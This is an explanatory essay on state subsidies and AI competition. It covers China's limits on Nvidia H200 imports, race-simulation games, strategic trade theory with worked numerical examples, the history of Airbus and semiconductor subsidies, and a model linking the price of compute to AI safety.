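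In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips for training AI models. The total might be below 200,000, less than a tenth of what Chinese companies had ordered. Each company had to explain why it needed the Nvidia chip instead of a Chinese one. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as temporary relief that would give Chinese chipmakers time to catch up. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 were still in storage in Hong Kong in November.

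Chinese AI companies and their government seem to differ in time horizon. An AI company needs compute now, because its rivals will not wait for better Chinese chips. The government also weighs the future income of Huawei and other chipmakers, and the danger of depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. It has accepted slower AI development today for the sake of independence later, not because it considers AI dangerous, and it might want its firms to go faster once domestic chips are good enough.

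Beijing learns something by asking companies to justify each purchase, but a company that wants more chips has a reason to exaggerate its needs. Companies also have ways around the limits. The US allowance is thought to be up to 100,000 H200s per company, and most of these must stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). A company with foreign data centers can therefore use chips that it can't import. Some buyers have gone through intermediaries, and AsiaOne reports that the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card, for over 35 billion dollars. The limits probably hurt a start-up with no foreign data centers more than they hurt ByteDance.

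### Simulation games with separate teams

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which people act out a race between firms and governments. The sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to use its research capacity, without knowing the others' choices. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes with dice.

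Some bargains came up repeatedly. American companies that were reluctant to build autonomous weapons often agreed to do so in exchange for resources or favorable policy. Companies tried to persuade governments to share the cost of safety work. Late in the game, American companies often partnered with their government, which gave them military protection while they kept the final decision on deploying the most advanced AI.

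Players also hid things from each other. Teams playing companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners as the race ended. In almost every session, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait, but no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern.

In a 2026 dispute over military AI, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and its relationship with the government broke down, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

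Games like this are useful for finding moves that a formal model might leave out, such as a company asking the state to fund its safety work, but they are poor evidence of how likely those moves are. The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on what happened in it and wrote the study. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They also designed the game so that companies would race ahead of any government that did not act early, which partly explains their finding that governments reacted too slowly. The players had no real money or lives at stake, which may have made them more willing to take risks.

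### The case for treating firm and state as one player

The games also produced some evidence that firms and states are not really separate. People playing China and its technology company spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, although the facilitators had presented them as separate teams. American companies usually sided with their government too, but more often acted without its knowledge. This may reflect how the players imagined Chinese companies more than how those companies behave. Of the 43 sessions, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, eight were fully online, and none of the in-person sessions was in China.

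The ties between real firms and governments provide better evidence. An essay in Phenomenal World traces modern information technology back to American defense spending and describes how Silicon Valley now pursues Pentagon contracts. Jacob Helberg, who founded a forum for technology and defense leaders in 2023, became a senior official in the State Department. When the government asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company suggested giving China access to leading American chips. Yet within months Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had personally and successfully lobbied President Trump to let the company resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, to China. The essay concludes that companies and security officials are closely allied but have different material interests.

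Firms' obedience is perhaps the strongest argument for modeling each country as a single player. Anthropic disagreed with the June directive but complied the same day. If firms always obey, a model can leave them out and still roughly predict what will happen once a government gives an order. But it may not predict how long the order will last. Washington lifted its restrictions in less than three weeks, after Anthropic made its commitments, and Beijing let in some H200s partly because demand for AI chips was soaring. A single-player model also could not explain why Chinese companies ordered two million chips that their government then stopped at the border.

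Treating a firm and its home state as one actor also hides disagreements inside the government. Phenomenal World describes a White House split over selling chips to China, with national security experts on one side and a business camp led by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, on the other. A government's goals can therefore change when one group gains influence over another, even if the technology and the foreign rival stay the same.

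## Why states subsidize firms against foreign rivals

A government that cared only about money could still have a reason to subsidize a firm that competes abroad. When only a few firms can supply a product, each earns more than it needs to stay in business, and economists call the excess a rent. If a subsidy leads a foreign firm to sell less, some of that firm's rent moves to the home firm. This transfer is called rent shifting, and the gain can exceed the cost of the subsidy.

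The theory comes from two papers by the economists Barbara Spencer and James Brander, both of which use two-level models. *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (1983) analyzed subsidies for research and development, such as Japanese and French support for robots in car factories. A simpler 1985 paper analyzed export subsidies. Economists call the field strategic trade policy, where "strategic" refers to how firms respond to each other, not to military importance (Spencer and Brander, 2008, *strategic trade policy*).

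### Two firms selling to a third country

This example illustrates the 1985 model with invented numbers. A home firm and a foreign firm sell the same product only in a third country, so each country's payoff is its firm's profit minus the subsidy. The price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. The firms choose their output at the same time.

A firm earns most by making (90 − r)/2 units when its rival makes r, so it cuts its output by half a unit for each unit its rival adds. Without subsidies, each firm makes 30 units and earns 900. If the home government pays its firm s per unit, the home firm makes 30 + 2s/3, the foreign firm makes 30 − s/3, and the price falls to 40 − s/3. The home country's payoff is (30 + 2s/3)(30 − s/3), which is highest when s is 22.5.

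| Home figure first | No subsidies | Only home subsidizes | Both subsidize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy per unit | 0, 0 | 22.5, 0 | 18, 18 |
| Output | 30, 30 | 45, 22.5 | 36, 36 |
| Total output | 60 | 67.5 | 72 |
| Price | 40 | 32.5 | 28 |
| Firm's profit, with subsidy | 900, 900 | 2,025, 506.25 | 1,296, 1,296 |
| Country's payoff | 900, 900 | 1,012.5, 506.25 | 648, 648 |

When only the home country subsidizes, the subsidy costs its taxpayers 1,012.5 and raises its firm's profit by 1,125, so the country gains 112.5. The foreign country loses 393.75.

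That gain depends on the foreign government doing nothing. If it answers with its own best subsidy, 16.9 per unit, the home country's payoff drops to 664, below the 900 it had at the start. When each government chooses its best subsidy given the other's, both set 18 per unit and each country's payoff is 648. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty against subsidies would help both countries. But mutual subsidies raise each firm's profit from 900 to 1,296, so the treaty would hurt both firms and, in Putnam's terms, give them a reason to oppose ratification.

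In the earlier contest, a state that valued winning exactly as much as its firm did lowered its own payoff if it was the only one to subsidize. When that contest is even, the foreign firm hardly changes its effort in response to a small increase by the home firm. In this market, however, the foreign firm cuts its output by half a unit for every unit the home firm adds, which makes the subsidy worthwhile for the home state.

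### Why the firm needs its government

Without a subsidy, the home firm would earn 1,012.5 instead of 900 if it made 45 units and the foreign firm then settled for 22.5. But the foreign firm has no reason to believe an announcement that the home firm will make 45, because if the foreign firm did cut back to 22.5, the home firm would earn even more, 1,139, by making only 33.75. A subsidy of 22.5 makes 45 units the home firm's most profitable choice, so the foreign firm has to take the announcement seriously. The subsidy thus commits the home firm to the output it would choose if it could move first and leave its rival to adjust.

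The 1983 model applies the same idea to research. Governments set research subsidies, then firms decide how much to spend on lowering their production costs, and finally how much to produce. Even without subsidies, firms spend more on research than would minimize their total costs, because lower production costs make a rival produce less. A subsidy adds to this waste, but a government that subsidizes alone still gains because the foreign firm cuts its research and output. If both governments subsidize similar firms, both countries lose, and their best joint policy would be to tax research.

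Spencer and Brander also find that governments would tax research rather than subsidize it if they could subsidize exports. Each would use the export subsidy to win sales and the research tax to remove the waste. They treated research subsidies as the more realistic case because international trade rules restricted export subsidies.

All of this works only if firms believe the government will keep its word. The 1983 paper argues that governments change tax and subsidy rates slowly and have a reputation to protect. It rules out a government that simply follows a corporation's directions. But governments can move quickly on AI, as Washington did when it reversed itself over Anthropic's models. A grant that a company has already spent on a data center is probably a stronger commitment than a promise of ten years of cheap electricity.

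### If output stood for risky speed

In an ordinary market, the rise in output from 60 to 72 lowers the price, and buyers gain 792. The two producing countries together lose 504, so the subsidy war leaves the world as a whole better off.

Now suppose that output stands for the speed of AI development, and that each unit, from either firm, causes each country 10 in expected harm. Without subsidies, each country's payoff is 300. A country that subsidizes alone can raise its payoff to 350, while the other's falls to −25. When both subsidize, each pays its firm 12 per unit, total output is 68, and each country's payoff is also 68.

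The danger makes the subsidies smaller but doesn't stop them, because the foreign firm cuts one unit for every two that a subsidy adds at home, so the total danger rises by only half as much as the home firm's speed. Governments stop subsidizing only when the harm to each country reaches 30 per unit. Even without subsidies, the firms would produce more than is best for the two countries together. With a harm of 10 per unit, they would produce 60 units in total, while a common rule that maximized the countries' joint payoff would allow 35 and give each country 612.5.

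These results depend on the foreign firm slowing down when the home firm speeds up. Spencer and Brander note that if more research at home leads the foreign firm to do more as well, a case they consider unusual, the home government should tax research instead. That case may matter more for AI. If one lab's restraint leads its only rival to slow down too, as in Gan's model, a government might gain by holding its own lab back.

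### When firms compete on price

Eaton and Grossman, in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly*, found that the best policy often changes from a subsidy to a tax if firms compete by setting prices. Suppose each firm sells 40 units when their prices are equal, and that a firm gains one sale for every 1 it charges below its rival's price and loses one for every 1 above. Each unit still costs 10. Without any policy, both firms charge 50 and each country earns 1,600.

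If the home government taxes exports at 30 per unit, the home firm raises its price to 70. The foreign firm can now charge more without losing customers, so it raises its price to 60. The home firm sells only 30 units, but its country earns 60 on each, counting the tax revenue, for a total of 1,800. A subsidy of 30 per unit would lead both firms to cut their prices and would reduce the country's payoff to 1,000. If both governments choose their best tax, each sets 40, both firms charge 90, and each country earns 3,200 at the buyers' expense. In reality, buyers would buy less at these prices, so the example exaggerates the gain.

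Eaton and Grossman argue that the best policy depends on the difference between how the foreign firm responds and how the home firm expects it to respond. If the home firm treats foreign output as fixed when it would actually fall in response to higher home sales, the home firm sells too little for its country's good, and a subsidy corrects this. If the home firm treats the foreign price as fixed when it would actually rise in response to a higher home price, the home firm charges too little, and a tax corrects this. If firms predict each other's responses correctly and export everything they make, the best policy is to leave them alone.

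AI labs commit to a quantity when they order data centers years in advance, and they compete on price when they cut prices to win customers from similar models. Governments support AI research more directly than AI exports. Spencer and Brander state that their case for research subsidies still holds under price competition if the products differ slightly, but they don't work this out in their 1983 paper.

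### What a government would need to know

Even in the example that favors subsidies, a country that subsidizes alone can raise its payoff by at most 12.5 percent. A subsidy of 45 per unit, twice the best rate, would bring no gain, and a larger one would cause a loss. In the price example, subsidizing when a tax was right reduced the country's payoff by more than a third.

The example also assumes that a dollar of subsidy costs taxpayers a dollar. Spencer and Brander note in their 2008 survey that taxes distort the economy, so raising a dollar costs more than a dollar. If each dollar costs the country an extra 11 cents, a subsidy of 22.5 brings almost no gain. A smaller subsidy could still pay, but at an extra 33 cents no subsidy would. They also note that governments may be drawn to declining industries rather than profitable ones, and that the best policy can be a tax when there are more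 firms at home than abroad.

### Free entry

Rent shifting works only if firms earn rents, and new firms can compete those rents away. Suppose entering the market in the quantity example costs 324. Four firms then share the market, each making 18 units at a price of 28 and just covering its costs. The effect of a subsidy now depends on where new firms can enter.

If there is one home firm and only foreign firms can enter or leave, a home subsidy of 18 per unit doubles the home firm's output and drives out one foreign competitor. The price stays at 28 and the home country gains 324. But if new home firms can also enter and claim the subsidy, they do so until five home firms supply the whole market and the price has dropped to 10. The foreign firms have all left, but taxpayers have spent 1,620 and the home firms earn no rent.

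China's AI industry, with its dozens of developers and freely available models, seems closer to the second case. But most newcomers can't afford to train a frontier model, so there may still be rents to win at the top of the market.

### Scarce chips and researchers

A subsidy also draws workers and materials away from other industries. Colacicco (2023) points out that most research applying this kind of competition to international trade leaves out the markets for those inputs. Avinash Dixit and Gene Grossman raised the problem in 1986, using a model in which several high-technology industries need the same limited supply of scientists.

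Suppose the home country has two industries like the one in the table, and just enough researchers for each to make 30 units. Together the industries earn 1,800. A subsidy then draws half of the second industry's researchers into the first. The first industry now makes 45 units and its payoff rises to 1,012.5, the same gain as before. But the second industry makes only 15 units, its foreign rival expands, and its payoff falls to 562.5. The country's total falls from 1,800 to 1,575. Subsidizing both industries equally would only raise researchers' pay, because there are no more researchers to hire.

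The same problem arises within AI when labs compete for a fixed supply of chips. A government that helps one lab buy more leaves fewer for other labs, universities and hospitals. If two rival governments subsidize purchases from that supply, total compute can't rise, and much of the money goes to chip sellers through higher prices. Scarcity would then limit how much the subsidies speed up the race. Over several years, higher prices could lead manufacturers to build more capacity, which would weaken that limit.

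### Products that become more valuable as more people use them

Many technologies are worth more when more people use them, because users can share files, tools and technical standards. Economists call this a network externality. Buyers ignore the benefit to other users, so they buy less than would be best for everyone. A subsidy can correct this underbuying as well as move profits between countries.

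*Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* adds network effects to the theory. In its model, all customers live in the home country, so the home government cares about them as well as its firm. If the two firms' products are unrelated, the foreign government gives no subsidy because it has no rent to gain. The home government still pays a third of its firm's research costs without a network effect, because cheaper products help its citizens, and about 45 percent when the effect is fairly strong (0.4 on the model's scale from 0 to 1).

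When the network effect is weak and the products are close substitutes, the foreign country loses more from the competition in policies than the home country gains. If the effect is stronger, the home country's gain can exceed the foreign country's loss. Both countries gain if the effect is strong enough and the products are complements or only weak substitutes. Both gain more easily when research makes products better, which raises demand directly, than when it only makes them cheaper.

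In this model, an agreement between governments to stop subsidizing could leave both countries worse off, whereas under the standard theory they should make such an agreement. Sometimes the home government should even subsidize imports, and when the products are substitutes, both countries gain only if it does. Both can gain under an import tax only when the products are complements.

The results come from numerical examples that the paper does not fit to any real industry. American and Chinese AI models often do the same jobs, which suggests they are fairly close substitutes. In the paper's example of moderate substitutes, the foreign country always loses. The paper's model also leaves out harm from the product itself. If wider use of AI brought more danger, a subsidy that corrected one externality would make another worse.

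### Estimates from real subsidies

In the IMF working paper *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors*, Rotunno, Ruta and Verma (2026) estimated how recent subsidies affect trade and income. Because records of government spending are patchy, they used data from 2023 and 2024 to relate the value of subsidies to the number of subsidy measures, then applied that relationship to counts from earlier years. By this estimate, subsidies to goods industries between 2015 and 2023 averaged 1.8 percent of those industries' value added in China, 1.3 percent in the United States and 0.6 percent in the European Union. China's rate rose from 1 to 2.6 percent over the period.

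They put the changes in subsidies into a model of world trade with 20 sectors, the ten largest subsidizers, and one group for all other countries. Eight sectors count as strategic because they include at least one product on a US government list of advanced technologies. Firms in the model earn no rents, so it does not test rent shifting. In the model, subsidies can help a country because industries become more productive as they grow. Doubling a manufacturing industry's workforce raises its productivity by 4 to 16 percent, depending on the industry. The model also includes the competition for workers that the standard example omits.

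If China alone changed its subsidies, its exports in strategic sectors would rise by about 12 percent in the long run, and American and European strategic exports would fall by around 2 percent. Subsidies by the United States or the European Union alone would raise their strategic exports by only about 2 percent, partly because both direct more of their support to other sectors, such as agriculture. If every country's subsidies changed, China's share of world electronics exports would rise from 39 to 45 percent, while its textile and farming industries would shrink as workers left them.

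The subsidies raise wages in most countries, but they cost more than they bring in, and world income falls. Adding the tariffs that the United States and China had in place by March 2026 increases the loss to 0.3 percent of world income and turns China's gain in strategic exports into a 4 percent fall.

The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. When all countries subsidize, China's strategic exports rise by 5 percent if the model leaves out the productivity gains from larger industries, and by more than 40 percent if it uses different estimates of those gains. World income falls in each version. The subsidy figures leave out tax breaks and cheap loans, so they probably understate total support. The model assigns no subsidies to services, so it covers support for chipmakers but not for companies that sell access to AI models.

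Rotunno and colleagues' IMF model takes subsidies and tariffs from the data, rather than having governments choose them, and calculates how trade adjusts. In the model, the United States gains slightly from its 2025 tariffs, but only because most of its trading partners did not retaliate.

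## What aircraft and semiconductor subsidies achieved

Economists have looked for evidence of rent shifting, which the IMF's estimates do not test, in industries with few producers, especially large aircraft and memory chips. In the 1970s European and Japanese governments tried to help their firms in these industries catch up with American ones, and the firms did catch up. But a subsidy can help a firm and still cost its country more than it brings in, and it can benefit the country while making the world as a whole poorer.

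### Airbus, Boeing and their governments

In 1967 the French, British and West German governments agreed to pay the entire cost of developing a European wide-bodied airliner, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*. The plane became the A300, which the Airbus consortium first delivered in 1974. European governments have mostly supported Airbus through launch aid, a loan toward developing a new plane. Airbus repays the loan out of sales, so taxpayers bear much of the loss if the plane sells badly.

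Governments have helped Boeing less directly. Military and NASA contracts paid for research that Boeing could also use in civilian jets, and Washington State, where it builds many of its planes, gave aircraft makers a lower tax rate.

The United States and the European Community agreed in 1992 to limit both kinds of support. In 2004 the United States complained about Airbus to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the European Union responded with a complaint about Boeing. Both won in part, and the WTO allowed both to retaliate. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariff Suspension Continued in U.S.-EU Aircraft Dispute*, the American tariffs were 15 percent on new aircraft and 25 percent on more than 150 other products, and the European tariffs were 25 percent on $4 billion of American goods. In the standard theory, a government answers a foreign subsidy with its own. These governments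 also imposed tariffs that hurt other industries, and studies of the aircraft market leave out that harm.

In June 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years. Air Freight News reported that the deal set up a working group to discuss the dispute over past aid to Airbus, which remained unsettled. The United States could restore its tariffs if European support crossed "a red line", according to the White House's *On the Record Press Call by United States Trade Representative* (2021).

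The truce still holds, but it is under strain. In July 2026 the EU extended its suspension, subject to review, and the United States had not brought back its own tariffs, according to Gafta (2026), a grain and feed trade association. Air Freight News describes the extension as indefinite. On June 29 the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, had announced a record loan to Airbus of three billion euros ($3.4 billion) for research and development. Boeing asked the US government to demand a full account of the terms (The Standard, *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*). In October Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said he still had no details and the loan might violate the truce. The EU rejected the charge, according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026). Rogelberg (2026), in *The U.S. and EU could break their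 tariff truce*, writes that the dispute could also endanger the wider trade deal that set American tariffs on European goods at 15 percent.

A loan contains a subsidy only if its interest rate is below the market rate. Greer's complaint shows how hard it is for one government to check another's promise not to subsidize, even in an industry with two large firms and after more than 20 years of litigation and negotiation.

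### Who gained from the A300

*Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman 1988) estimated what would have happened if Europe had never supported the A300. In its model, the A300 and Boeing's 767 are interchangeable, and each company chooses how many planes to build each year. Each company spends $1.5 billion on development, and its production costs fall by about 13 percent each time its total output doubles. Baldwin and Krugman chose the remaining values to match the market in 1984, when the two companies sold 48 planes at about $50 million each and Airbus had 40 percent of sales. They then removed Airbus and calculated what Boeing would do as a monopolist. Only the firms make choices in this model, since European policy is fixed and the US government does nothing.

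Without Airbus, the 1984 price would have been $69 million. The table shows the effect of Airbus's presence in millions of 1974 dollars, with the total for the three regions in the last row. The results depend on the yearly discount rate, which sets how much less a future gain counts than a present one.

| | Buyers' gain, at 5% | Loss to taxpayers or Boeing, at 5% | Net, at 5% | Net, at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
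| Europe | +1,434 | −1,471 | −37 | +587 |
| United States | +2,298 | −5,277 | −2,979 | −2,262 |
| Rest of the world | +1,805 | 0 | +1,805 | +2,368 |
| World | +5,537 | −6,748 | −1,211 | +693 |

The subsidy helped the firm. In the simulation, the A300 loses money even before counting interest on the investment, so private investors would not have funded it.

It is much less clear whether the subsidy helped Europe. Europe roughly breaks even at 5 percent, gains at 3 percent and loses almost $900 million at 10 percent. Any gain comes from cheaper planes rather than captured profits, because the subsidy did not keep Boeing out of the market and Airbus earned no rent on the A300. Spencer and Brander's simplest model has no domestic buyers, and Baldwin and Krugman warn that such models can mislead when a country buys much of what it makes. The world as a whole loses from the subsidy at 5 percent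 and gains at 3 percent.

The answer also depends on what airlines would have done without the A300. The table assumes that airlines that bought one between 1979 and 1981 would have waited for the 767, which arrived in 1982. If their demand had disappeared instead, Europe would have had a net gain of about $1 billion at a 5 percent discount rate. Baldwin and Krugman consider waiting more realistic, since a three-year delay could hardly have mattered enough to eliminate that demand.

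They also had to guess how strongly airlines react to prices. In the table, they assume that a 1 percent price rise cuts sales by 2 percent. If it cuts them by 1.57 percent, the subsidy costs $301 million and European buyers gain almost $2 billion. If it cuts them by 2.5 percent, the subsidy costs around $2 billion and European buyers gain about $1 billion. As long as airlines can wait, the United States loses and the rest of the world gains in every combination of price response and discount rate that Baldwin and Krugman tried.

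Two economists whose comments appear with the study questioned its assumptions about what would have happened without Airbus. Catherine Mann pointed out that McDonnell Douglas, another American manufacturer, might have entered this market if Airbus had not. Boeing would then have had no monopoly to lose, and buyers would have gained less from Airbus. Richard Harris objected to treating Boeing as unsubsidized, given its defense work.

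### What happened when governments limited the subsidies

Irwin and Pavcnik (2001), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, used actual prices and sales to study the 1992 agreement, which capped direct support at 33 percent of a plane's development cost and banned production subsidies. They estimate that the prices of Airbus and Boeing planes rose by about 3.7 percent afterward, roughly the increase their market model would predict from a 5 percent rise in the cost of building each plane.

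Airlines everywhere therefore seem to have paid more once governments subsidized less. This suggests that the subsidies had helped buyers, but Irwin and Pavcnik could not show that the world as a whole had benefited, because they had no data on what taxpayers spent. They also had no unaffected market for comparison. Their estimate of the price rise ranges from 3.7 to 9.4 percent, depending on which other influences on prices they control for.

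Their work raises two further doubts about rent shifting. First, the rent available to shift was shrinking. If costs fall by about 20 percent with each doubling of output, the margin between a wide-bodied plane's price and the cost of building one more fell from 14 percent of the price in the early 1970s to less than 1 percent in the late 1990s. If experience does not lower costs, the margin fell from 36 to 15 percent. Second, the right policy is uncertain, because Irwin and Pavcnik found mixed evidence on whether the two companies compete by setting prices or quantities. In Eaton and Grossman's theory, that difference can decide whether a government should subsidize exports or tax them.

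Sales of a new plane are also hard to forecast. In 2001 the French, German and British governments were expected to cover about a third of the $12 billion cost of developing the A380, a giant airliner meant to compete with Boeing's 747. Irwin and Pavcnik estimated that at a 20 percent discount Airbus would sell 38 a year, or 760 over 20 years, and that the A380 would take more sales from Airbus's own large planes than from the 747. Airbus ended production in 2021 after delivering 251.

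### Japan's VLSI project and the 16K memory chip

Krugman (1984) observed in *The U.S. Response to Foreign Industrial Targeting* that many American business and labor groups took it for granted that foreign governments' unfair practices had badly hurt the United States. Japan's success in memory chips was one of their main examples.

Japan's Very Large-Scale Integration (VLSI) project ran from 1976 to 1980 and brought together five competitors: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. It cost about 70 billion yen (about $300 million), and the government lent the companies around 40 percent of that, to be repaid out of profits. About 100 researchers from the five companies worked in a joint laboratory on shared problems, such as the equipment that prints circuits and the quality of silicon crystals. Most of the money went to the companies' own laboratories, which developed the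 chips they would sell against each other.

The project produced about 1,000 patent applications and helped Japanese suppliers build better chipmaking equipment. By the early 1980s Japanese companies were selling most of the world's 64K memory chips, the successors to 16K chips. It is hard to tell how much the project contributed to those sales, because the participants were already among Japan's strongest electronics companies, invested heavily on their own, and had privileged access to Japanese customers.

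Baldwin and Krugman studied that last advantage in *Market Access and International Competition* (1988), a simulation of American and Japanese competition in 16K chips from 1978 to 1983. In their model, protected sales at home give Japanese firms experience, which lowers their costs and allows them to export. Without protection, these firms would have been uncompetitive both abroad and in Japan. Yet Japan lost more than it gained from protection, because its buyers paid more for chips and its producers earned too little profit to make up for it.

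The 16K study suggests that government policy helped the firms but did not help the country. However, it tests the effect of a closed market, not of the VLSI subsidies. Its result also depends on how closed that market was. Baldwin and Krugman could not measure this directly, so they inferred it from low American sales in Japan.

### Sematech

In 1987, 14 American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed the research consortium Sematech to regain ground from Japan. It had about $200 million a year, half from its members and half from the Defense Department. It worked on manufacturing methods instead of chip designs so that rivals could cooperate without revealing their products. It first developed these methods at its own plant in Austin, Texas, but soon put more of its money into helping American suppliers improve their equipment.

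American companies regained the largest share of the world chip market in 1993. Sematech may have contributed, but the popularity of Intel's processors also helped, as did Korean companies that took memory sales from Japan.

In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compare research spending by Sematech members and other American chip companies before and after Sematech began. They estimate that it cut members' spending on research and development by about 9 percent, or roughly $300 million a year.

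Companies might need a research consortium for two reasons. They may do too little research because competitors copy the results, in which case a consortium could commit them all to doing more, and a subsidy would make sense. Or they may waste money repeating each other's experiments, in which case sharing results would let them spend less. Lower spending fits the second explanation. It suggests that Sematech helped its members, but also that they had good reason to pay for it themselves, and Sematech did continue after its federal funding ended in 1996. The study does not show whether the United States as a whole gained.

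The estimate assumes that without Sematech, members would have changed their research spending in the same way as other companies. That may not be true, because the members were mostly large and established, and smaller, younger companies might have been increasing their research faster anyway.

Irwin and Klenow's earlier study of memory chips, from 1994, found that a company's costs fell by about 20 percent each time it doubled its total output. A company learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another company making one, but it learned as much from foreign companies as from domestic ones. A subsidy that speeds up learning at home therefore helps foreign producers too, which makes it better for the world but less useful for shifting rents.

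### How far the precedents apply to AI

High entry costs limit the number of frontier AI developers, as they do the number of aircraft makers, so there may be rents for governments to compete for. Europe's aircraft subsidies helped buyers because Airbus challenged what would otherwise have been close to a monopoly. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already compete with each other and with dozens of Chinese developers, so buyers would gain less from one more subsidized AI company.

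Learning by doing may be a stronger reason to subsidize AI than it was for chips. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory chips usually helped little with the next. But AI models can write code and run experiments for the models that replace them, so an early lead might last longer. Knowledge also spreads faster in AI than in aircraft manufacturing, however, because foreign developers can download and study an open-weight model on the day of its release.

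The military role in aircraft and chips carries over fairly well to AI. The Defense Department paid for half of Sematech, and Europeans have long argued that defense contracts subsidize Boeing. Contracts for military AI could likewise hide aid to a national champion and make a subsidy truce hard to enforce. Thomson Reuters' *US Section 232 aircraft no immediate tariffs* reports that in July 2026 President Trump accepted a finding that aircraft imports threaten US national security, although he chose negotiations over immediate tariffs. None of the studies of aircraft or chips estimates the value of security. A government that fears a foreign lead in AI might reasonably accept an economic loss like the one Baldwin and Krugman found for Japan, but it could not use these studies to show that the loss was worth it.

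AI changes much faster than aircraft. Airlines buy the same model of plane for about 20 years, and Airbus could wait until 1979 for large sales of a plane it first delivered in 1974. An AI developer that fell five years behind would be selling a product few people wanted. The legal remedies used against aircraft subsidies would also be too slow for AI. The United States waited 15 years for permission to retaliate over Airbus, and a subsidized AI model would be obsolete long before a similar case ended.

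Private funding is another reason for caution. European governments paid for an Airbus plane that investors probably would not have financed. The largest American technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, so a subsidy might mostly replace money they would have spent anyway. Sematech is the closer precedent for them, while Airbus is a better guide for a country whose companies cannot raise enough money to compete at the frontier. Taxpayers in such a country may have to wait a long time for a return, as they did with Airbus.

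The analogy is weakest on danger to third parties, because more AI development could also endanger people who neither make nor buy it. In the A300 simulation, Airbus's presence raises total sales from 542 planes to 971, and Baldwin and Krugman count the extra planes as a benefit to buyers. At the 3 percent discount rate, the world gains $693 million from Airbus, or about $1.6 million for each extra plane, so the gain would have become a loss if each of those planes had done more than that much harm to outsiders.

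By the same reasoning, limits on subsidies could be more valuable for AI than they were for aircraft. After the 1992 limits, airlines paid higher prices and only taxpayers clearly benefited. If an agreement made AI development more expensive and therefore slower, customers would also lose, but the slowdown would benefit everyone exposed to the danger.

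## How the price of compute changes safety

A treaty against subsidies would raise the price AI developers pay for compute, so they would buy less. Their systems would be less capable and might therefore be safer, but the developers would also have less compute for safety work. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model this tension in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, a single outsider, the "principal", sets the price each firm pays, aiming to make a disaster less likely.

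### What firms do with compute

Each firm buys compute at a price of r per unit and divides it between two uses. If it spends y units on performance and z units on safety, the results are:

p = B·yᵝ

s = A·zᵅ / pᶿ

Here p is the system's performance and s is its safety. A and B measure how productive the firm is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure the returns to compute. For example, if α is 0.5, quadrupling safety compute doubles safety. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because neural networks' performance had grown this way in many experiments. They had much less evidence that safety grows this way, mainly from a few benchmarks.

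Safety, s, is the odds against a firm causing a disaster. An s of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 percent chance that the firm does not cause one.

The exponent θ (theta) sets the tradeoff between safety and performance. If θ is 1.5, a 1 percent rise in performance lowers safety by about 1.5 percent unless the firm does more safety work. A high θ therefore means a large safety tax, which is the extra cost of deploying a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. Jensen and colleagues take the term from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

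The safety tax can be small or even negative. Few people would buy a self-driving car that often crashed, so a carmaker has to make its cars safe to sell many of them. Business customers may put similar pressure on AI developers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on an AI system and bear costs when it is unsafe. These companies pay more for access to a safer system, so the provider invests in safety to earn higher fees.

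That pressure depends on who the customers are. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, expects businesses and governments to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often know too little about the product and don't bear all the risks. A developer that uses a powerful model only inside the company has no outside customer to satisfy.

### Winning and disaster

The firms compete in a contest like the earlier one between two subsidized firms, except that a firm's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance instead of total effort. The winner receives a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and each firm loses d.

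Jensen and colleagues mainly assume that every firm can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, but they also consider a version in which only the winner can. Suppose a careful firm has a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, its careless rival has a 60 percent chance, and the careful firm wins three times out of four. The chance of a safe outcome is 54 percent (0.9 × 0.6) if either firm can cause a disaster, and 82.5 percent if only the winner can. Helping the careful firm win makes disaster less likely if only the winner can cause one, but has no effect if either firm can, unless it also changes how the firms behave.

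When every firm can cause a disaster, a firm's expected payoff is

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(y + z)

where σ (sigma) is the chance that no firm causes one. The firm weighs its own loss in a disaster but ignores everyone else's, so its decisions carry a catastrophe externality.

### One price for every firm

When identical firms all pay the same price for compute, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

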